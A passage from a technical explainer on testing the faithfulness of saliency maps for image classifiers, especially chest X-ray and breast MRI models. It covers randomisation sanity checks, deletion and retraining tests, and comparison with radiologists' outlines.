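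The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps one small window at a time. For windows $A$ and $B$ with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, variances $v_A$ and $v_B$, and covariance $v_{AB}$, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A,B) = \frac{k_1 + 2 m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2} \cdot \frac{k_2 + 2 v_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

The left factor compares average brightness, and the right factor compares pattern. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ keep the fractions stable. Identical windows score 1. To see what unrelated maps score, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise. The average scores were within 0.002 of zero on every measure.

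### Which methods passed

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports the weight test on Inception v3 and on two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test covered only the small networks. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. In the weight test, the maps from both guided methods stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat in the label test but still gave positive attributions to most of the digit.

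Grad-CAM passes this test less clearly than its reputation suggests, because the result depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM on Inception v3, its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two guided methods did.

For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept the sign of each attribution. In the absolute maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers of Inception v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high, so a person looking at them would have noticed little change. The correlation for signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

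Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from skeletal X-rays and computed a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. When they replaced all the network's weights with random values, the new map was nearly indistinguishable from the first. They also ran an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, on ordinary photographs. The filter uses no model or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

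After this result, researchers could no longer defend a method solely by how its maps looked. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe the weight test as widely used and warn that it may determine whether a method is accepted, so flaws in the test matter.

### Why some maps show the image whatever the weights

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so every zero pixel gets an attribution of zero. The background of an MNIST image is all zeros, so only the digit can appear in the map, whatever the model's weights. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by multiplying an image by random vectors instead of gradients, and the image's structure still dominated the products. On a chest film with black coded as 0, the same multiplication would leave the patient's silhouette in every map.

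Integrated Gradients has a similar factor, $x_i - x'_i$. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed Integrated Gradients maps with and without this factor while randomising an Inception network. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer of randomisation onwards, and SSIM was almost half as high. The integral did respond to the weights, but multiplying it by the factor made the input image reappear in the map. They advise users to compare both versions.

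Guided backpropagation redraws the image by another route, which Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out for a small convolutional network with random weights. Take one patch $y$ of the image and many filters $w$ with Gaussian weights of standard deviation $c$. A ReLU lets the signal through only for filters with $w^\top y > 0$, which all point to the same side as the patch. Averaged over many filters, their sideways components cancel and only the component along $y$ remains:

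$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, w \, \mathbf{1}[w^\top y > 0] \,\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The average filter is therefore a scaled copy of the patch. In an ordinary gradient, each filter also carries a weight from the layer above, which is negative as often as positive, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the copies add up and approximately reproduce the input for every class. Small filters improve the reconstruction because fewer of them are needed for a good average. Even 70,000 hidden units in a fully connected network gave a worse reconstruction than 64 filters in a convolutional one.

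Training makes the recovery partial because the first-layer filters come to respond mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the outlines remain. Nie and colleagues found that the convolutional layers of VGG-16 did nearly all of this filtering. Randomising the dense layers above them, which turn the features into class scores, made almost no difference to the guided map. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map significantly but left the guided map almost the same.

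Even the plain gradient can show edges in a simple enough network. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLU units are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is untrained.

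A third mechanism affects layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that distribute the class score backwards through the network, layer by layer, among the units that contributed to it. One common rule keeps only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1. A rank-1 matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the resulting maps are identical apart from scale.

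Two units per layer are enough to see it happen. Let each unit pass two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other:

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 1/3 \\ 1/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.502 \\ 0.498 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.498 \\ 0.502 \end{pmatrix}$$

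After five layers, the explanation hardly depends on the class it started from. On VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues got nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same image. They note that other researchers had used this rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network on 200 images. Of the methods they tested that alter the backward pass, only DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, remained sensitive to the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative relevance mix at each layer, and when they removed the mixing, it converged as well. One version of LRP, however, equals gradient times input on common ReLU networks and does not converge.

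### How far the tests themselves hold up

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the images in the original experiments made some methods look worse than they are. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network's map highlights the digit, and the correct map for the trained network does too, the two will agree even when the method is sound. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show one centred object.

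They therefore built tasks in which the right map should differ from the map for a random network. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digit images and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both picked out the relevant object, and both gave different maps for the random network.

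This evidence consists largely of example maps judged by eye, but it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It is compatible with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, since trained convolutional filters determine which patches remain in the map. It doesn't show that the bone X-ray map depends on the model. A chest film with a metal token in the corner may resemble the two-object tasks more than MNIST, so it makes sense to run the test on films from the hospital.

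The similarity measures are also disputed: *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that noise gets excellent scores. If two windows have zero covariance, the right factor of SSIM shrinks to $k_2 / (k_2 + v_A + v_B)$, which is about 0.004 when both variances are 0.1 and $k_2 = 0.0009$. A noisy gradient map therefore looks very sensitive to the weights, partly because it would resemble no other map anyway. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

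The way the maps are prepared for comparison can also change the result. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Scaling each map by its minimum and maximum lets a single extreme pixel set the scale for all the others. Hedström and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the attributions instead.

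Binder and colleagues also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's computation in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer above them can make the score depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups of units of equal size feed a unit with random weights, and one group's activations are ten times as large as the other's. When the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time. In ResNets, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

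These points make partial randomisation hard to interpret. Hedström and colleagues tried starting from the bottom layer, which destroys the features before later layers can use them. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to about 0.001 after the first step whether they started from the top or the bottom, but the maps, including those from guided backpropagation, changed faster when they started from the bottom. Averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to remove the advantage of noise, narrowed the gap between the best and worst methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16.

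Their other revision avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the attributions of each map into 100 bins, computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measures the relative increase after the tester has randomised the whole network:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the map from the random network. A positive $q$ means that the map became less orderly. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods, which reverses the 2018 ordering. But in some settings a control that assigned random attributions also beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP, though by small margins. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74. That is an improvement, but too small to justify using either one to rank methods.

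Binder and colleagues rightly conclude that the test should be used only for a yes-or-no answer. In an experiment on 1,000 ImageNet images, they found that guided backpropagation and several LRP versions were better than the gradient at locating regions whose blurring lowered the score. An edge-like map can do well in this experiment if most classifiers use the outlines of the main object. It may mark useful regions without showing how one classifier differs from another.

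### What a fail and a pass allow

If a map stays much the same after every weight in the network is randomised, it fails the test and is unsuitable for debugging this model on this kind of image. A developer wants to know whether the pneumonia classifier learned to use the metal token, and the map would look much the same if the classifier had learned nothing. Noise does not explain the similarity, because it makes maps look less alike. Randomising every weight also removes most of the concern about surviving features, although the architecture remains. The result does not necessarily apply to the same method on another task.

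A pass shows only that the map is sensitive to the weights. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and drew the resulting noise would pass. Gupta and Arora (2019) give a more realistic example in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*. They compute gradient times input for every class and keep a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest positive or the lowest negative score for it. With random gradients and 1,000 classes, only a pixel or two in every thousand would be kept by chance, and the map does go almost blank when they randomise any layer. Their rule may well remove irrelevant pixels, but the blank map is no evidence that the pixels it keeps on the trained network are the ones that drove the score.

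An assessor can run the weight test as follows:

1. **Images.** Take at least 200 from the setting where the model will work, including some with any suspected spurious cue. Sixt and colleagues used 200 with bootstrap intervals, Binder and colleagues used 1,000, and Hedström and colleagues used between 300 and 1,000, depending on the experiment.
2. **Randomisation.** Replace all the weights, confirm that accuracy has fallen to chance, and repeat with five different seeds. For 200 images, this takes 1,200 maps including the originals. Randomising the top layer alone is a useful extra check on whether the map depends on the class.
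3. **Comparison.** Scale each map by its root mean square and compute the rank correlation, with SSIM as a second measure. Use the form of the map that people will see: if the screen shows absolute values, test absolute values, and report the signed result separately. Compare Grad-CAM maps on their original coarse grid, before any stretching. Treat a correlation near −1 as a failure, because it means the same picture with the colours reversed.
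4. **Controls.** Run an edge detector through the whole procedure as if it were an attribution method. It must score 1, since it ignores the weights. Fresh random noise must score about 0. Also measure how closely the trained model's map resembles the edge map.
5. **Threshold.** Fix it before looking at any results. The published tests supply no agreed cut-off, but a reasonable convention is to fail the map if the 95 per cent interval for the median rank correlation lies wholly above 0.5, pass it if the interval lies wholly below 0.2, and call anything else unresolved.
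6. **Reporting.** Give the model version, the method and its settings, the baseline, the number of images and seeds, the interval and both controls. With invented numbers, an entry might read: "Integrated Gradients, black baseline, absolute values, 200 chest films, 5 seeds: median rank correlation 0.63 (0.60 to 0.66) after full randomisation; similarity to edge map 0.41; fail."

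## Checking that the highlighted regions drive the output

A map can depend on the trained weights and still mark the wrong part of the film. A tester can check whether the marked region drove the score by removing that region from the image and running the model again. If the red patch on the lower right lung accounts for the pneumonia score of 0.93, the score should fall when that patch is removed, and fall much less when another patch of the same size is removed instead.

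### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in the paper that introduced RISE. In the deletion test, the software ranks the pixels by their values in the map, sets the highest-ranked batch to zero, runs the model, and repeats until the image is blank. Plotting the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels removed gives a curve, and the area under it is the deletion score:

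$$D = \int_0^1 p_c\big(x_{-t}\big)\, dt$$

Here $x_{-t}$ is the image without the top fraction $t$ of its pixels. A low score is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

Suppose a chest X-ray is divided into four equal regions, and the classifier relies mostly on a metal token in one of them. Removing the regions in the order given by a faithful map might lower the predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.93 to 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and finally 0.05. With a map that ranks the token's region last, the probabilities might be 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.05. If the points are joined with straight lines, the areas under the two curves are 0.32 and 0.75. A lower area is better, so the map that exposes the token gets the better score. The test doesn't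 require a radiologist to locate the pneumonia.

On ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50 network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108, LIME 0.122, Grad-CAM 0.123 and a sliding grey square 0.142. The insertion test ranked them in the same order. RISE may have an advantage on the deletion test because it builds its maps in a similar way, by dimming regions to zero and recording the probability. The comparison also included no random ranking, so it doesn't show how much better than chance any of the four methods was.

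The insertion and deletion tests replace missing pixels differently. If the software restores an oval region on a plain grey canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon, so Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas for insertion to avoid sharp edges. Blurring didn't work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used a constant value there. Both tests can still mislead, because a blurred canvas can reveal some of the missing content and a constant value can create sharp edges.

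### Retraining on the damaged images

When the probability falls during deletion, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be failing on a kind of image it never saw in training. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs got only 0.5 per cent of the damaged ones right. New networks trained on damaged photographs got 63.53 per cent right, compared with 76.68 per cent for networks trained and tested on intact ones.

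The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because the altered images were unlike its training images. A deletion curve for that network would drop sharply no matter which saliency map the tester used.

Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. Because the new network has learned that the replaced pixels carry no information, a drop in its accuracy is better evidence that the original pixels were useful. If the map is good, removing its highest-ranked pixels should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random.

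By this standard, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, despite its extra computation. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random rankings. If a pixel's gradient is +2 in one noisy copy and −2 in the next, SmoothGrad gives it 0 and SmoothGrad-Squared gives it 4.

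ROAR requires a lot of computation. Testing eighteen attribution methods at five levels of removal on three image datasets, with five networks for each combination, takes 1,350 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs for eight methods, and for that reason used the much smaller CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in that test.

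A more serious problem for a safety assessor is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that will be deployed. Suppose the pneumonia classifier relies entirely on the metal token, and a faithful map marks the token on every film. ROAR paints over the token and trains a new network, which learns to classify from the lungs instead. Accuracy hardly drops, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They suggest looking for a sharp drop at higher levels of removal, when the last redundant feature is removed. Such a drop would show that the token and the lungs both predict pneumonia, but not which of them the original classifier used.

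Their own demonstration on artificial data shows how far apart the two questions are. Each example has 16 features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a} z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\,\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]$$

The hidden value $z$ determines the label, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are non-zero, so only four features carry information about the label. The noise $\eta$ affects all the features together, while $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate for each. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking had put the informative features first. With retraining, accuracy held until those 12 features, 75 per cent of the total, were gone and they began removing the informative ones. They took this as a success for ROAR.

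But the fitted model does use the 12 features. Its weights are proportional to

$$\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}^\top \mathbf{d}}{\lVert \mathbf{d} \rVert^2 + 0.01}\, \mathbf{d}$$

and the second term is generally non-zero for every feature. The uninformative features act as suppressor variables: the model uses them to estimate the shared noise and subtract it. Removing them without retraining lets the noise back in and does real damage to this model. Retraining allows a new model to cancel the noise with the features that remain. ROAR correctly identified which features carry information about the label, but someone assessing a finished classifier usually wants to know what that classifier uses.

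Retraining doesn't remove every bias either. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. When ROAR removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still carry most of the lost information, whereas removing a smooth blob takes out a whole area. Grad-CAM's good score in ROAR may be partly due to this bias.

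Random masks can also do well when the tester adds pixels instead of removing them. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) started from blurred brain scans and chest X-rays, restored the pixels that each map ranked highest, and plotted the model's performance against the amount of information in the image. ScoreCAM (a relative of Grad-CAM that weights feature maps by their effect on the score) and XRAI (which ranks whole regions by their Integrated Gradients values) did well overall, but random masks beat established methods on some of the class probability curves.

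### Filling the gap less visibly

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw in ROAR, which is that the shape or position of the removed region can reveal the answer. For example, a network might have to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A perfect map marks the object, which is then replaced with grey. The retrained network can use the position of the grey patch to answer correctly, so its accuracy stays at 100 per cent and ROAR gives the perfect map the worst possible score.

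They analyse this with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels the software removed, and $x'$ the image after it has filled the holes. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the class, which is roughly what ROAR measures. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the tester wants to know. The second is the information in the shape of the removed region. The third cancels some of this shape information if the network can't work out the shape from the filled image.

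In the left-or-right task, the class carries one bit of information. After the object is removed, the remaining pixels contain 0 bits about the class and the mask contains 1. A grey patch reveals the mask completely, so the third term, which is subtracted, is 0 and the total is 1 bit. If the filling made the hole undetectable, the third term would be 1 and the total would be 0, which is the correct result for a perfect map. The mask could also reveal the class in chest X-rays if maps for pneumonia tend to be compact and maps for healthy patients scattered.

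Rong and colleagues' method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removed region harder to detect. The rankings of attribution methods also become more consistent. Under the older tests, the ranking of Integrated Gradients and two smoothed versions of it depended on whether the tester removed the most or the least important pixels first. With ROAD, Rong and colleagues could also skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99 per cent. For an assessor, it matters more that the test then runs on the actual classifier.

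*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* finds the bias towards blurry maps in ROAD as well. Averaging the neighbours also works poorly on diffuse disease, because a patch in the middle of a large opacity has only cloudy neighbours, so the filling puts the opacity back. The score stays high, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the patch didn't matter. The method works much better on a small metal token surrounded by plain film.

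Vision transformers allow a cleaner kind of removal. Attention masking sets the attention weights of the removed patches to zero and rescales the rest. With $s_{ij}$ for the raw attention score between patches $i$ and $j$, and $m_j = 0$ for a removed patch and 1 otherwise, the new weights are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{m_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\, e^{s_{ik}}}$$

If a transformer gives three image patches attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tester removes the first patch, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. No replacement pixels are needed. But this method doesn't work on ordinary convolutional networks, and a transformer may still behave oddly on an image with most of its patches missing if its training included few such images.

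### How the replacement changed the result in breast MRI

Poolpol and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in a medical task. They used 1,022 breast MRI samples from the public ODELIA challenge dataset, each showing one breast with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They split the samples by patient into 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier, a Medical Slice Transformer, processes an MRI volume slice by slice and uses a second transformer to combine the slices.

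They compared seven methods of producing the map, including Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and attention rollout, which appeared above. Last-layer attention shows only the final layer's attention from the classification token to the patches. Grad-SAM weights the attention maps by the gradient of the class score. Gradient Attention Rollout uses these gradients in every layer of the rollout, and GMAR uses them to weight the individual attention heads.

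Poolpol and colleagues ran the deletion test on the class-specific methods, removing patches in steps of 5 per cent and replacing them in four ways. The first two replacements were "black" and "white", set to −10 and +10 in scans normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so both were beyond any value in the test images. The third was the lowest value in the scan itself, and the fourth was attention masking. The scores below are averages over the three classes, and lower is better.

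| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Image minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| GMAR (first version) | 0.355 | 0.369 | 0.376 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, the best method scored 0.346 and a random ranking scored 0.355, a difference of 0.009 with overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.340 to 0.353 and 0.348 to 0.363). Someone who ran only this test would reasonably conclude that none of the maps was worth showing. Under attention masking, the same method scored 0.336 and the random ranking scored 0.512. This difference of 0.176 is about twenty times as large, and the confidence intervals are far apart.

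The best method's score was nearly the same in both tests. Almost all of the change came from the random ranking, whose score rose from 0.355 with black patches to 0.512 with attention masking. A black patch far outside the normal range seems to disrupt the classifier wherever it lands, so removing irrelevant tissue lowers the confidence about as fast as removing the lesion. If a ruined scan always gets the same three probabilities, the confidence averaged over the three classes is one third, because the probabilities add up to 1. Consistent with this, every score in the black column lies between 0.346 and 0.358. With attention masking, the classifier keeps much of its confidence until the tester removes a region it relies on, so the test can better separate a good ranking from a random one.

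A replacement can also create a difference between two equally uninformative maps. Suppose one ranks a compact block of patches first and the other ranks scattered patches first. If the classifier reacts to the sharp edges around each black square, blacking out the scattered patches will lower the score faster and make the second map look more faithful. The replacement may also resemble evidence. Malignant tissue tends to show up bright in contrast-enhanced breast MRI, so a white square could push the score towards cancer.

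Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods depends on the replacement. For the top two this is weak evidence, since Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout are never more than 0.010 apart and their intervals overlap in every column. The change in the gap between good maps and random ones is a much firmer result. (Some of the smaller figures also need care. The study gives GMAR's deletion score under attention masking as 0.412 in one place and 0.445 in another.)

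Insertion gave broadly similar results under attention masking, with scores of 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for random. But Grad-SAM, which had clearly beaten random in deletion, scored only 0.525, and its interval overlapped with that of the random ranking. Over the first 30 per cent of deletion, Gradient Attention Rollout did slightly better than Grad-CAM, at 0.110 against 0.117. A manufacturer that chose the test after seeing the results could make several of these methods look better or worse than they are.

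The best two methods lead partly because their maps are computed for a specific class. Last-layer attention and attention rollout each produce one map for all classes, and they scored 0.407 and 0.413 under attention masking. For a fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's score then worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, putting it behind both attention methods.

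#### Why HiResCAM came behind Grad-CAM

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to be more faithful than Grad-CAM, but here it scored worse (0.417 against 0.336), and under black masking it did no better than random. Their proof of its faithfulness covers only convolutional networks that end in a single fully connected layer, but the breast MRI classifier is a transformer, with a second transformer that merges the slices. Removing one patch changes the attention weights of all the others, as in the example with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so gradient times activation only estimates the effect of removing a patch.

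This explains why HiResCAM wasn't guaranteed to do better, but not why Grad-CAM did. Averaging the gradients may have removed noise that HiResCAM kept. Grad-CAM's map of a malignant case was also more diffuse than the others, which may improve scores on deletion tests. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't establish that Grad-CAM is generally better on transformers, because HiResCAM did better in the versions averaged over classes, scoring 0.421 against Grad-CAM's 0.475.

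#### What the classifier's accuracy means for the test

The classifier was right in 57 per cent of the test cases and found 53 per cent of the malignant ones. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful to a model however well the model performs. This is correct by definition, because a faithful map shows what drives the model's output, whether or not that output is right.

The test may still work less well on a weak classifier. If the confidence starts at 0.45, deletion has little room to lower it, and a low-confidence prediction may depend on faint cues spread over the whole scan. With 116 test cases and one architecture, the ranking of the methods could easily be different for a stronger model. The finding about black masking is more likely to apply to other models, because Hooker and colleagues saw the same collapse in a network that classified intact photographs well.

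An assessor running such a test should therefore choose the replacement in advance, preferably attention masking for a transformer and a ROAD-style filling for a convolutional network, and include a second replacement as a check. Every table of scores needs a row for the random ranking. If random removal already ruins the predictions, as it did in the black column, the test can't be used to judge the maps, and the assessor should report the result as "uninformative", whatever the scores are.

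### Comparing maps with experts' outlines

In much of the medical literature, researchers instead test maps by measuring how well they overlap with radiologists' outlines of the disease. This shows whether a map finds the disease, which matters if clinicians will use it for that, but not whether it marks what the model used.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues ran the best-known early test of this kind in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They used two public collections of chest X-rays, one with outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one with boxes around pneumonia. The test sets had 246 and 601 positive films, respectively. The team trained convolutional classifiers on yes-or-no labels and computed saliency maps with eight methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, smoothed Integrated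 Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI.

Their measure treats every pixel as a separate yes-or-no decision. Precision is the share of marked pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map marks. Lowering the threshold for "marked" usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the resulting curve summarises this trade-off, and a perfect map scores 1. For comparison, they trained networks directly on the outlines or boxes. They also used a crude control that is the same for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the training and validation films.

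| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (smoothed Integrated Gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average outline, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Of the eight saliency methods, only XRAI located disease significantly better than the average outline, a fixed picture of where disease usually is, and XRAI failed the same study's weight randomisation test. Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend that anyone who wants to locate disease should train a network to do so. For other purposes, comparing the saliency maps with those networks is a little unfair, since the classifiers behind the maps never saw an outline in training.

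The average outline also shows that apparent successes can be misleading. It scored 0.465 for pneumonia without using the patient's film, because pneumonia tends to appear in certain places. A method that drew a soft blob over the lower lungs of every patient would look reasonable to many readers without showing which regions drove the model's output.

Arun and colleagues had no human score to compare with. A later benchmark, which produced the CheXlocalize outlines, provided one. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten findings on chest X-rays, and three others outlined the same films independently. Of the seven saliency methods tested, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet network was generally the best. On average, its overlap with the reference was 24 per cent lower than that of the three radiologists, and its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29 per cent less often than the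 point they chose. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76 per cent lower than theirs. Its overlap was significantly better than theirs for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation.

The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time. This may be because Grad-CAM's grid was too coarse for a thin tube, or because the network recognised very sick patients by other signs, and the overlap score can't distinguish between these explanations.

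Researchers still use these tests. *MedicalPatchNet* uses the CheXlocalize outlines to compare Grad-CAM and two related methods with a classifier designed to be interpretable. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps, found that 95 per cent corresponded fully or partly with the expected abnormality, and rated the maps' plausibility at 4.39 out of 5. All 100 came from correctly classified films, where one would expect the maps to look most plausible. The clinicians still saw signs in nine of them that the model was responding to artefacts, which is more useful to a developer than the average rating.

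Volumes are harder than single films because the map has to highlight the right slice as well as the right spot. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues (2025) asked a radiologist with five years of experience to judge 50 maps from each of three collections without knowing which method had produced them. The maps were Grad-CAM maps for a three-dimensional ResNet and attention maps for a Medical Slice Transformer, an earlier version of the kind of classifier in the breast MRI study.

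| | Grad-CAM on ResNet: right slice | Grad-CAM on ResNet: lesion core | Attention on transformer: right slice | Attention on transformer: lesion core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast MRI | 23 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Chest CT | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Knee MRI | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Total | 37 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 136 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

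The Grad-CAM maps marked the right slice in 37 of 150 cases and the core of the lesion in none, so they are useless for directing a radiologist's attention. A single reader made these yes-or-no judgments, but a second reader probably wouldn't change that conclusion. The attention maps found the right slice far more often, though in the knee they marked the torn cartilage itself in only three cases.

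The experiment changed the classifier along with the explanation method, so it doesn't establish that attention maps explain models better than Grad-CAM does. The ResNet was weak on knees, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69 against the transformer's 0.85, so it may not have been using the tear. On breasts it reached 0.91, which makes a weak classifier a less convincing explanation for Grad-CAM's poor result there. When Poolpol and colleagues applied both kinds of map to the same transformer, Grad-CAM did better than attention in the deletion test, at least when it explained a specific class. They used different scans and asked a different question, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

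### What a match or a mismatch can mean

The table below lists the simplest possibilities for a film that shows both a lesion and a metal token, when the radiologist has outlined the lesion.

| | Map is faithful | Map is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model used the lesion** | Map marks the lesion: match | Map marks something else: mismatch |
| **Model used the token instead** | Map marks the token: mismatch | Map may mark the lesion: match. It may also mark some third place: mismatch |

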